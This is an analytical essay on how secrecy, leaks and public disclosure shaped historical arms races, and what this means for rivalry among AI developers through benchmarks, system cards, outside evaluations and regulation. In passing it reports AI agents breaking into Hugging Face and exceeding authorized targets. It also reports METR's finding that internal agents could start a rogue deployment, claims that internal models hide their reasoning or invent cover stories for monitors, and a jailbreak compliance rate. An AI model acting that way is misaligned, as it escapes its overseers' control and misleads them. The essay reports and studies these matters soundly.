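Planning for the worst can make sense for the side that does it. If falling behind would be ten times as bad for a government as buying weapons it turns out not to need, it should buy them whenever the chance of needing them is above one in 11. But this calculation treats the rival's program as fixed. That was nearly true in 1909, when Germany said it would build the same number of ships whatever Britain did. In the 1960s, however, American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more of its own. AI developers can change their plans within months, so overestimating a rival is more likely to provoke a response now than it was in 1909.

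It is also easier to convince a worried rival of strength than of restraint. Many Americans believed Khrushchev's exaggerations, which confirmed what they already feared. Tirpitz and Nixon truthfully denied what their rivals suspected, but the rivals did not believe them. Such denials require proof that something does not exist, which is harder to supply in some cases than in others. Attachés could have inspected slipways, and satellites could find launch pads, but a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes anthrax. AI models are closer to the vaccine plant, since outsiders can't tell from a data center what its owner is training.

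Historians remember these cases because the errors were large and expensive, so we can't infer from them how often uncertainty speeds up a race. Governments also underestimate their rivals. Houghton notes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence that officials who had once thought Germany was ahead did not expect a Soviet atomic bomb before 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If American officials had foreseen this, they might have rushed to expand their own arsenal sooner, or tried harder to reach an agreement while they still had a monopoly.

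## Open secrets and public announcements in arms races

Governments in the arms races above were wrong about their rivals, but those in the following cases had most of the facts right. Events in these cases depended more on who else knew the facts and whether anyone stated them publicly.

### Truman's hint to Stalin

On July 24, 1945, eight days after the first American atomic test, President Harry Truman walked around the conference table at Potsdam and told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. There seems to be no official record of the conversation, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* collects four people's later accounts. Truman recalled that Stalin showed no special interest and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Winston Churchill, who was about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. Truman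 did not say that the weapon was atomic in any of the four accounts.

Soviet spies had told Stalin about the project three years before Truman learned of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. But Truman boasted in a note on the back of a photograph that Stalin had not understood the hint.

Truman and Stalin both knew that the Americans had an atomic bomb project close to success, so this was mutual knowledge. Stalin also knew that Truman knew it. But Truman did not know that Stalin knew, so it was not mutual knowledge at the second level. This is state 2 in the earlier example of two labs, where one side has learned the other's secret and the other has not noticed. Stalin could probably tell from the vagueness of Truman's hint that Truman thought he was unaware of the project, and he did not correct that belief by asking questions.

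The hint changed little. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled Stalin saying he would tell his chief atomic scientist to hurry, but the Soviet project stayed fairly small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a huge expansion. Hiroshima made the bomb public, but it also proved that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it, so we can't tell from the timing whether publicity alone moved Stalin.

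### Satellites that neither side mentioned

After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, John F. Kennedy worried that the Soviets would also interfere with American spy satellites, especially if the United States admitted to having them. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) describes how he put the whole program under strict secrecy. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 had already concluded that acknowledging the satellites would compel the Soviets to react. Richard Leghorn, whose company built the camera for the first of them, had argued against secrecy. According to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), he thought it made the satellites look like espionage, which was the worst way to defend them politically.

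The National Security Council (1962) adopted a policy that did more to keep anyone from having to answer for American reconnaissance satellites than to hide them. Officials would not deny that the United States photographed other countries from space, but they would avoid the word "reconnaissance" and say "observation" where they could. They could tell selected allies more, but only orally, so that the Soviet bloc could not get usable evidence that the United States had officially acknowledged the program.

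Soviet officials protested privately against satellite reconnaissance in 1961 and early 1962. They relaxed their demand for a ban in 1963, after launching many satellites of their own, according to the CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* of January 1964. By then each government knew that the other was photographing it, and each had good reason to think the other knew this.

In 1966 five senior American officials considered whether to announce that the United States was photographing the Soviet Union from satellites. In the State Department's *Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance* (1966), they judged that Soviet leaders already knew about the satellites and roughly how well they worked, but that an announcement would still force those leaders to react. Soviet leaders would have to admit to their own people and armed forces that American satellites could photograph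 the country. They could not pretend to be surprised without looking negligent, and China would accuse them of colluding with Washington.

The officials thought Moscow might respond with protests, large-scale camouflage, or boasts about missiles that no satellite could find. Such boasts, true or false, could lead Americans to demand more weapons. This was an American forecast and is not evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. In March 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that space photography had shown American fears about enemy missiles to be exaggerated. Newspapers printed the remark, and no crisis followed.

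In the first strategic arms agreements, signed in May 1972 and known as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that this phrase was a euphemism that included reconnaissance satellites. The two governments shared enough knowledge to sign a treaty about the satellites, though neither had officially told its public that they existed. The American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to tell the public because the satellites were already widely known and would make it credible that the United States could catch cheating. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it.

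President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites in October 1978, when he needed to persuade Americans that a second agreement was verifiable. According to Richelson, the State Department found that the consequences some officials had feared did not follow. The announcement also did little good, since the public remained worried about the agreement. But by 1978 the Soviet Union had its own satellites and a treaty that protected them, so its calm response doesn't show that an announcement would have been harmless in 1962.

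The silence caused problems for analysts and officials. In January 1962 a Pentagon official complained that secrecy was keeping analysts from preparing to use pictures from a new camera and had already harmed national security. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, pointed out in 1974 that officials had to break the rules or seem evasive when anyone asked how they would verify an agreement.

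### Why a rival may help to keep a secret

Governments have also kept quiet about each other's part in wars. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea for two years, and American officials knew and worked to keep it secret (Arbitter 2020, *Book Review*). In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that leaders hide such interventions to keep a war limited, since secrecy protects them from pressure at home to escalate. He calls the rivals' silence collusion, although it was mostly tacit. According to Lawfare, Carson finds that refusing to acknowledge an intervention can help even after it becomes widely known.

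ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes some of these open secrets as "common knowledge". They may have been close to common knowledge between the two governments, but the group that matters often includes voters, generals and allies. A president can ignore something only he and his rival know much more easily than something these others also know, and know that he knows.

Publicity of this kind affects payoffs as well as beliefs. In the labs' stag hunt, each lab gets 4 if both hold back and 3 if it races alone. Suppose that both labs know about a dangerous capability, and that once it becomes public, investors or voters punish any lab that holds back, which lowers that lab's payoff by 1.5. Each lab now gets 2.5 if both hold back and still gets 3 if it races alone, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab will race even if it is certain that the other will hold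 back.

Publicity creates pressure for restraint if the public fears the technology more than falling behind. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. The test was meant to be secret, but the crew's illness became news around the world, and protests against fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The treaty allowed underground tests, which frightened the public less, and both superpowers continued them.

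### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel has never officially said it has nuclear weapons. Most analysts think it had built its first by 1967 and now has dozens. In September 1969, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently agreed that the United States would stop pressing Israel about its program as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor declared one. Two months earlier, Henry Kissinger had advised Nixon that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb would be almost as dangerous as the bomb itself, because it might lead the Soviet Union to offer Arab states a nuclear guarantee.

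Israel stayed silent about its arsenal even after Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at its Dimona reactor, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper in 1986. Since then, its neighbors have had little doubt that it has nuclear weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of deliberate ambiguity, by contrast, the big power doesn't know whether its rival is armed. Israel mainly withholds an acknowledgment, which other governments would have to respond to.

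Egypt's government, for example, could ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 without openly accepting an Israeli monopoly. American presidents could support Israel without explaining why they tolerated its nuclear program but opposed others. We can't tell how much difference the silence made, because Egypt also wanted American aid and had made peace with Israel in 1979. The silence did not stop Iraq and Libya from seeking nuclear weapons.

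Israel's official silence about its nuclear weapons also makes arms control harder. No inspectors check how many weapons Israel has or how safely it keeps them. Arab governments have complained for decades of a double standard, and a ban on nuclear weapons in the Middle East is hard to negotiate with a country that won't say it has any. Israelis can't debate the arsenal freely, and Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for revealing details of it.

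### The announcement of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, without announcing it. An American plane picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific a few days later, and on September 23 Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. Moscow learned from the announcement that the Americans could detect its tests, much as it would learn from Gilpatric's speech in 1961 that they could count its missiles. The Soviet news agency replied that there had been a lot of blasting for construction work, and that the country had had the secret of the bomb since 1947.

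On January 31, 1950, Truman directed his officials to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Soviet test clearly prompted the debate that led to this decision, but Truman's public announcement of the test may not have. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who campaigned for the new weapon, and the military chiefs had access to the secret evidence of the test. They would have had the same argument for the hydrogen bomb if Truman had not announced it.

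Senator Edwin Johnson's disclosure in November 1949 had a more visible effect. He mentioned on television that American scientists were trying to make a far more powerful bomb, and a debate among a few officials soon reached the newspapers. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a rush to build it. He wrote in his diary that Truman said Johnson's remark had caused so much public excitement that there was no real alternative to going ahead. Truman also asked his advisers whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and they said yes.

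The Soviet capability was therefore a reason to build the weapon, and publicity made it harder to delay the decision. Truman may have exaggerated the public pressure to make the decision easier on Lilienthal. In October 1949 he had also approved a large increase in the production of ordinary atomic bombs, but officials had been planning that since before the Soviet test, so it should not count as a response to either the test or the announcement.

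### The Indian and Pakistani tests

The effect of publicity is easier to see in South Asia. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. By the late 1980s Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb too, and in 1992 its foreign secretary said publicly that it had the components. After 1974, neither country tested a device or declared itself a nuclear power until May 1998. India announced five tests on May 11 and 13, and Pakistan announced five on May 28 and a sixth two days later.

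Pakistan had known for 24 years that India could build a bomb, and had left its own untested for about a decade, but it tested 17 days after India did so publicly. President Bill Clinton had telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif repeatedly and offered aid and weapons if Pakistan held back, but Sharif said the pressure at home was too strong.

India's tests had also changed how Pakistan's restraint would be seen. Before May 1998, people could explain in many ways why Pakistan had not tested. Afterwards, the world was watching to see if Pakistan would match India, and not testing could look like proof that it was unable or afraid to.

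Pakistan had other reasons to test besides the public challenge. Its engineers had never tried a complete weapon, and the tests gave them useful data. India also claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb, which would have been a new capability, although many outside experts doubt that it worked properly. A week after India's first tests, India's home minister warned Pakistan that the strategic situation had changed and that it should alter its policy on Kashmir. Pakistan might have responded to this new threat even without a public outcry. Still, the public challenge explains better than any of these reasons why Pakistan tested within weeks.

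The tests also forced the United States to respond, because its law required sanctions against any newly nuclear country that set off a bomb. Clinton imposed them on India on May 13 and later on Pakistan. But once both countries were open about their weapons, they could negotiate about them. In February 1999 they agreed to give each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests. A few months later they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir, so openness had not made them cautious enough to avoid a limited war.

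### What a government gives away by revealing

In December 1995, American satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test, and the American ambassador showed a picture to Indian officials. The story appeared in the press, and India did not test. But Indian engineers learned from the episode what the satellites could see. Before the 1998 tests, they worked mostly at night and disguised their preparations, and American intelligence missed them.

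Green and Long analyze this kind of trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of secret military capabilities. Revealing a capability may impress a rival, but it may also help the rival defend against it. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the state could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it. The satellites did not meet the second condition in 1995, because India could hide its work by covering equipment and choosing when to work.

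Keeping a capability secret can be just as harmful. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, start with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't told anyone about it. The machine can't deter enemies who don't know about it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the further danger that technology may spread in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long. This danger seems especially relevant to AI, since rivals can learn from a demonstration that an approach works and is worth copying.

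### Inspections that reveal too much

Restraint often depends on verification, which requires openness. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for openness is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack the other side or outbuild it.

In their model, state A monitors state B, which is tempted to arm. Suppose everything they dispute is worth 10 in the long run. Without a deal, A attacks at once to stop B from arming, which leaves A with 6 and B with 3. If B cheats on a deal, it gives up 0.35 for a 30 percent chance of acquiring weapons in each period, which could get it 7 from a conflict. If both sides discount the next period by 10 percent, the paper's formulas imply that B will keep the deal only if A has at least a 73 percent chance of noticing an attempt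 that hasn't yet succeeded.

If A's spies and satellites are that good, a deal can work without inspections. If they aren't, B has to let inspectors in. But if what the inspectors learn would raise the value to A of attacking from 6 to more than about 6.19, no division of the 10 will keep both sides in the deal. A would want to use its advantage, and B would want to shut the inspectors out and arm. So a small military advantage can ruin an agreement that would have saved both sides from a war.

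Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because that would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared inspections because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

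Coe and Vaynman also discuss Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Iraq feared that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein, because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly failed to see this motive and took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two sides could have avoided the 2003 war if openness had not conflicted with security. That is a strong claim, since it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power if it had been sure he was disarmed.

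The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed to watch a single factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

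The three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of exposure may explain only part of that spending, because the governments involved had plenty of other reasons to arm. Coe and Vaynman chose these periods because they differ widely, so the cases suggest that the problem can arise in many settings, but they don't show how much of the spending it explains.

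AI developers would probably find it especially hard to verify a limit without exposing their secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large physical objects that look different from civilian ships. AI models resemble cyber weapons in this respect. Inspectors would also need to check the computers that hold the secrets a lab most wants to protect. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether each side is complying, provided both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Labs could let such an inspector publish its findings, because a public statement that every lab is keeping to an agreed limit would give each one a reason to continue, without showing any of them how to catch up.

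## Whether public AI evaluations create common knowledge

Without an inspector that they all trust, AI developers learn about each other mainly from published tests of their models. A published result can create common knowledge of what a model can do, and of what follows from that, if it meets four conditions:

1. All the relevant rivals see it.
2. Each rival can tell that the others have seen it.
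3. The measure means the same thing for each developer.
4. Readers draw the same conclusion from it.

If only the first two hold, rivals have common knowledge of a score. Lewis's account also requires them to reason alike from it, and they may not. Even modest doubts about how a rival reads a result can prevent restraint. In the labs' stag hunt, a lab holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose lab A is certain that lab B has seen an alarming result. A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B understands the score as A does, and if so, an 80 percent chance that B sees it as a reason to hold back. A therefore puts the chance that B holds back at 64 percent, which is below two-thirds, so A races.

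### Two scores for one model

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, usually with a public leaderboard. Rivals are more likely to see benchmark results together than any other results. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI models into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model's score on this benchmark, 99.9 percent, in its first paragraph. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published an article disputing an older model's low score. By publicly disputing its score, a company shows its rivals that it has seen the leaderboard and expects them to have seen it too.

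But the 99.9 percent came from only one of two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes both. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps between the setups for later models. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

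| Model | Developer | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November 2026, OpenAI had the best score with the adapted setup and Anthropic had the best score with the standard setup, so each could truthfully call itself the leader.

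OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard setup had handicapped the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. The standard score is a better guide to the underlying models, but the adapted score is closer to what people can get out of them in practice.

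Many readers got a comparison that mixed the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapted setup, spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the standard one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still an enormous improvement. Because people saw the exaggerated comparison and saw others repeating it, it may have come closer to common belief than the accurate one did.

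Readers also disagreed about what the score implied. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model was AGI, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, since nobody knew how robust the ability was. The implications of a score can also change within a year. Faisal reports that by December an entrant in ARC Prize's competition had scored 91.25 percent on the previous version of the test using open-source software that runs offline, up from the last winning score of 24.03 percent. A high score on that version therefore no longer shows that someone has a frontier model.

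Combining many tests removes some of this confusion. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an index from the research organization Epoch AI put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, while one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable ahead at its highest setting and level with Astra at the next setting down. The leading American developers can therefore be fairly sure they all know that their released models are close. This knowledge may not encourage restraint, since in *Racing to the Precipice* two teams that have common knowledge of a tie cut safety almost to zero.

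### Tests that developers run on themselves

Developers also publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Rivals surely read them, but each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds. For instance, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI designed an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic can't tell from those figures how its own models would compare, or how much OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on similar situations.

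Basic details can be missing too. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that GPT-6 Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations, according to TNW. Without that number, readers can't judge small differences in the hallucination rate. OpenAI's launch post gave the rate as 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. That difference would be about two answers on a test of 100 items and 220 on a test of 10,000.

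The magazine Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that change and four others. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8 to 78 percent before settling at 83. Two rivals who read the post a few hours apart could have seen different figures while each assumed the other had seen the same ones. Some of the changes favored Anthropic. A specialist at another company told Fortune that scores often shift just before a launch because testers are still finalizing the test setup. He suggested companies should say what they have changed.

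Even so, rivals can learn about a model they cannot use by reading its system card. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering the model to the general public.

### The same test for every developer

An outside evaluator can give rival models the same test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten. Each company could see that the other's model had taken the same test and that the other company had read the results. The leading developers therefore probably had common knowledge that at least two of them had models with this ability. Ten attempts were too few to show which model was better.

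METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists two models from the spring of 2026, with METR's range of uncertainty in parentheses:

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
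| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Both companies can agree on these figures and still draw different conclusions from them. Someone worried about what a model might occasionally manage on its own would focus on the 17-hour figure, while someone deciding whether to rely on it at work would focus on the three-hour figure.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 97 of the 170 tasks METR was then using came from a collection in which about 34 percent of tasks have public solutions. Models have probably seen those solutions in training, but it is unclear how many of the 97 tasks have them. METR has since added tasks, but it warns in the title of a recent post that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

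### What the companies keep inside

The results so far concern models that a company has chosen to release or describe. To learn about the others, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning and confidential information about how the companies used them. METR published its findings in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

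METR found a modest gap between public and internal models. It put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that the best internal ones were probably at 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. That difference could easily be noise, since the range for the public figure ran from 5 to 61 hours. The gap was clearer at 80 percent success, with public models at about 1.5 hours and internal ones at three to four. URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, adds that none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by May 19, when METR published. The internal models were therefore at most about three months ahead of what outsiders knew.

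METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it hard to shut down. All four companies received a draft a week before publication. This finding may be the closest an AI evaluation has come to creating common knowledge of a danger, because four rivals had supplied the evidence and each knew that the others had. METR also largely avoided the problem in Ding's model, where a warning can suggest a lead, by not ranking the companies and trying not to invite comparisons between them.

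METR acknowledges weaknesses in the process. Any company could have withdrawn unannounced, so outsiders can't tell whether one did. The four that took part could remove or anonymize confidential details, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the omission mattered to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless argues that regular reviews of whole companies are more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at release. Such reviews can cover a model during the months when only its developer is using it.

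By November 2026 the gap seemed much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Outsiders had already seen signs of these abilities when a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

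Employees who worry about safety may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. After the article appeared, every major developer could know that both companies had something much stronger, and that its rivals knew this too. The article didn't show how much stronger, although both companies published pretraining loss figures at around the same time.

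According to Mills, some people want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders benefiting only through particular products. Public evaluations would then track the frontier less and less closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag before release makes pacing harder to sustain. Researchers also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for their monitors. If so, a developer may misjudge its own model, and a rival that saw all the developer's test results would make the same mistake.

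### Reports that go to governments

Some laws require developers to disclose internal information, but mostly to officials rather than rivals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

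The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set threshold of training compute. Most of the leading American developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. They have to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which leaves some doubt about how far it covers a model that a company uses only in-house.

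Everyone in the industry knows about these laws, so it is common knowledge that regulators receive information the public doesn't. The information itself stays private, and a lab that has filed an alarming report doesn't know whether its rivals have filed one too.

Regulators could change that without revealing any developer's lead. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports that does not identify the developers. If a summary stated that every large developer had reported the same kind of incident, each would learn that all the others had the problem too, and that the others had learned the same thing. If it stated only that "some" developers had reported it, none of them could tell which others had.

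### Open weights and foreign evaluators

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it. Rivals don't have to trust the developer's account, and the developer can't secretly alter the copies they are testing. Several leading Chinese companies publish weights, so American evaluators have been able to study their models closely.

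In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. On software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

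Other laboratories could check such results, but the US government also told readers what to conclude from them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could accept every number and still read the report as an advertisement, or as a sign that the US government meant to win a race.

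DeepSeek and CAISI later gave different estimates of the gap. In its April 2026 technical report on V4, DeepSeek said that it trailed the best models by about three to six months. CAISI, which included some non-public tests, put the lag at about eight months. ARC Prize, which works for neither government, lists a DeepSeek model from October 2026 at 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, below the 89.2 percent of an Anthropic model from June. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because that DeepSeek model is one of the company's smaller ones. It may well be common knowledge that China's published models trail America's best, but not by how much, and a rival's estimate of its chances depends on the size of the gap.

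Chinese developers' technical reports have usually described training methods and ordinary benchmark scores in detail but covered dangerous capabilities less. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested both Chinese and American models for such capabilities. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", though some had entered its warning zone. Evaluators in each country therefore apply their own thresholds to the other's models, and they can test only those that have been released. American evaluators have better access, because they can run Chinese models on their own computers, while Chinese evaluators can test most of the leading American models only through a service that the developer controls.

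Even with a model's weights, testers can more easily show that the model has an ability than that it lacks one. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, whose weights are not public, went from scoring 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with software that Nvidia built. A low score can therefore mean that testers haven't yet found the best way to use the model.

### How much the rivals really share

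There is a good case that evaluations of released models create common knowledge, or something close enough to it. Developers watch the same leaderboards, use each other's products and can check any one score against dozens of others. They don't need to be certain, because a high enough level of common belief can sustain cooperation. Whether GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, every serious rival must have known that the model was far better than the one OpenAI had released two months before, and that the other rivals knew this too.

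A shared leaderboard may make labs more confused about each other's unreleased models. Each lab knows how far its own internal models exceed its public scores but has to guess how far its rivals' do. Two labs with equal public scores could each believe that their hidden model is ahead, though at most one would be right. Each could also fear that the other's hidden model is better. Both labs base these guesses on the same leaderboard, and in Morris and Shin's models people give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies.

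Published evaluations most often fail to create common knowledge because readers draw different conclusions from them. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as giving GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6 percent on a measure of alignment, four times the previous best, but he describes the same model as "pretty misaligned". The second most common reason is that a measure doesn't mean the same thing for every developer, mainly because companies use different setups and thresholds. Rivals rarely miss important published results, so more scores for released models would add little. They would learn more if the same outside evaluator tested unreleased models at every company, especially if the companies had agreed beforehand which results would be a reason to stop.

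## Leaks, rumors and announcements that rivals answered

Developers also learn about each other from leaks, rumors and companies' own announcements. When a rival acts soon afterwards, the timing alone is poor evidence that it was responding. If four rivals each made one notable release a month on average, at random times, there would be about an 85 percent chance of at least one release in the two weeks after any given event.

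A better test is whether a rival departed from its existing plans for computing power, staff or release dates after the news arrived. Companies rarely publish such plans and may change them for reasons outsiders can't see. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. A change that looks like a rival's response to the news could therefore result from a government decision.

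### DeepSeek's R1

On December 26, 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported that its final training run had cost about $5.6 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone could download R1's weights, and in DeepSeek's own tests the model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming.

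Specialists noticed R1 at once, but the wider reaction came a week later, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Donald Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". The main facts had been public for at least a week. Investors may have needed that long to understand them, but seeing everyone else read the same story also gave them a new reason to sell.

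Many people mistook $5.6 million for the full cost of R1, although DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Some investors thought AI would now need fewer chips, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's costs fitted the industry's usual trend and that limits on chip exports to China mattered more than ever.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on January 27 that the company would "pull up some releases". He did not say which, and OpenAI's next major model came out when the company had said it would.

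| What American companies and officials did | What they had planned before R1 | Departure from plan? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31 | In December, OpenAI had promised it for around the end of January | No |
| OpenAI gave free users access to o3-mini | No public plan | Possibly |
| OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning in February | OpenAI had kept most of it hidden | Yes, and Altman credited R1 |
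| Meta reportedly assigned teams of engineers to study R1 | No known plan | Probably |
| Meta said on January 24 that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025 | In October, Meta had told investors to expect significant growth | Unclear |
| The US government began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April | Biden administration officials had already discussed restricting it | Unclear |

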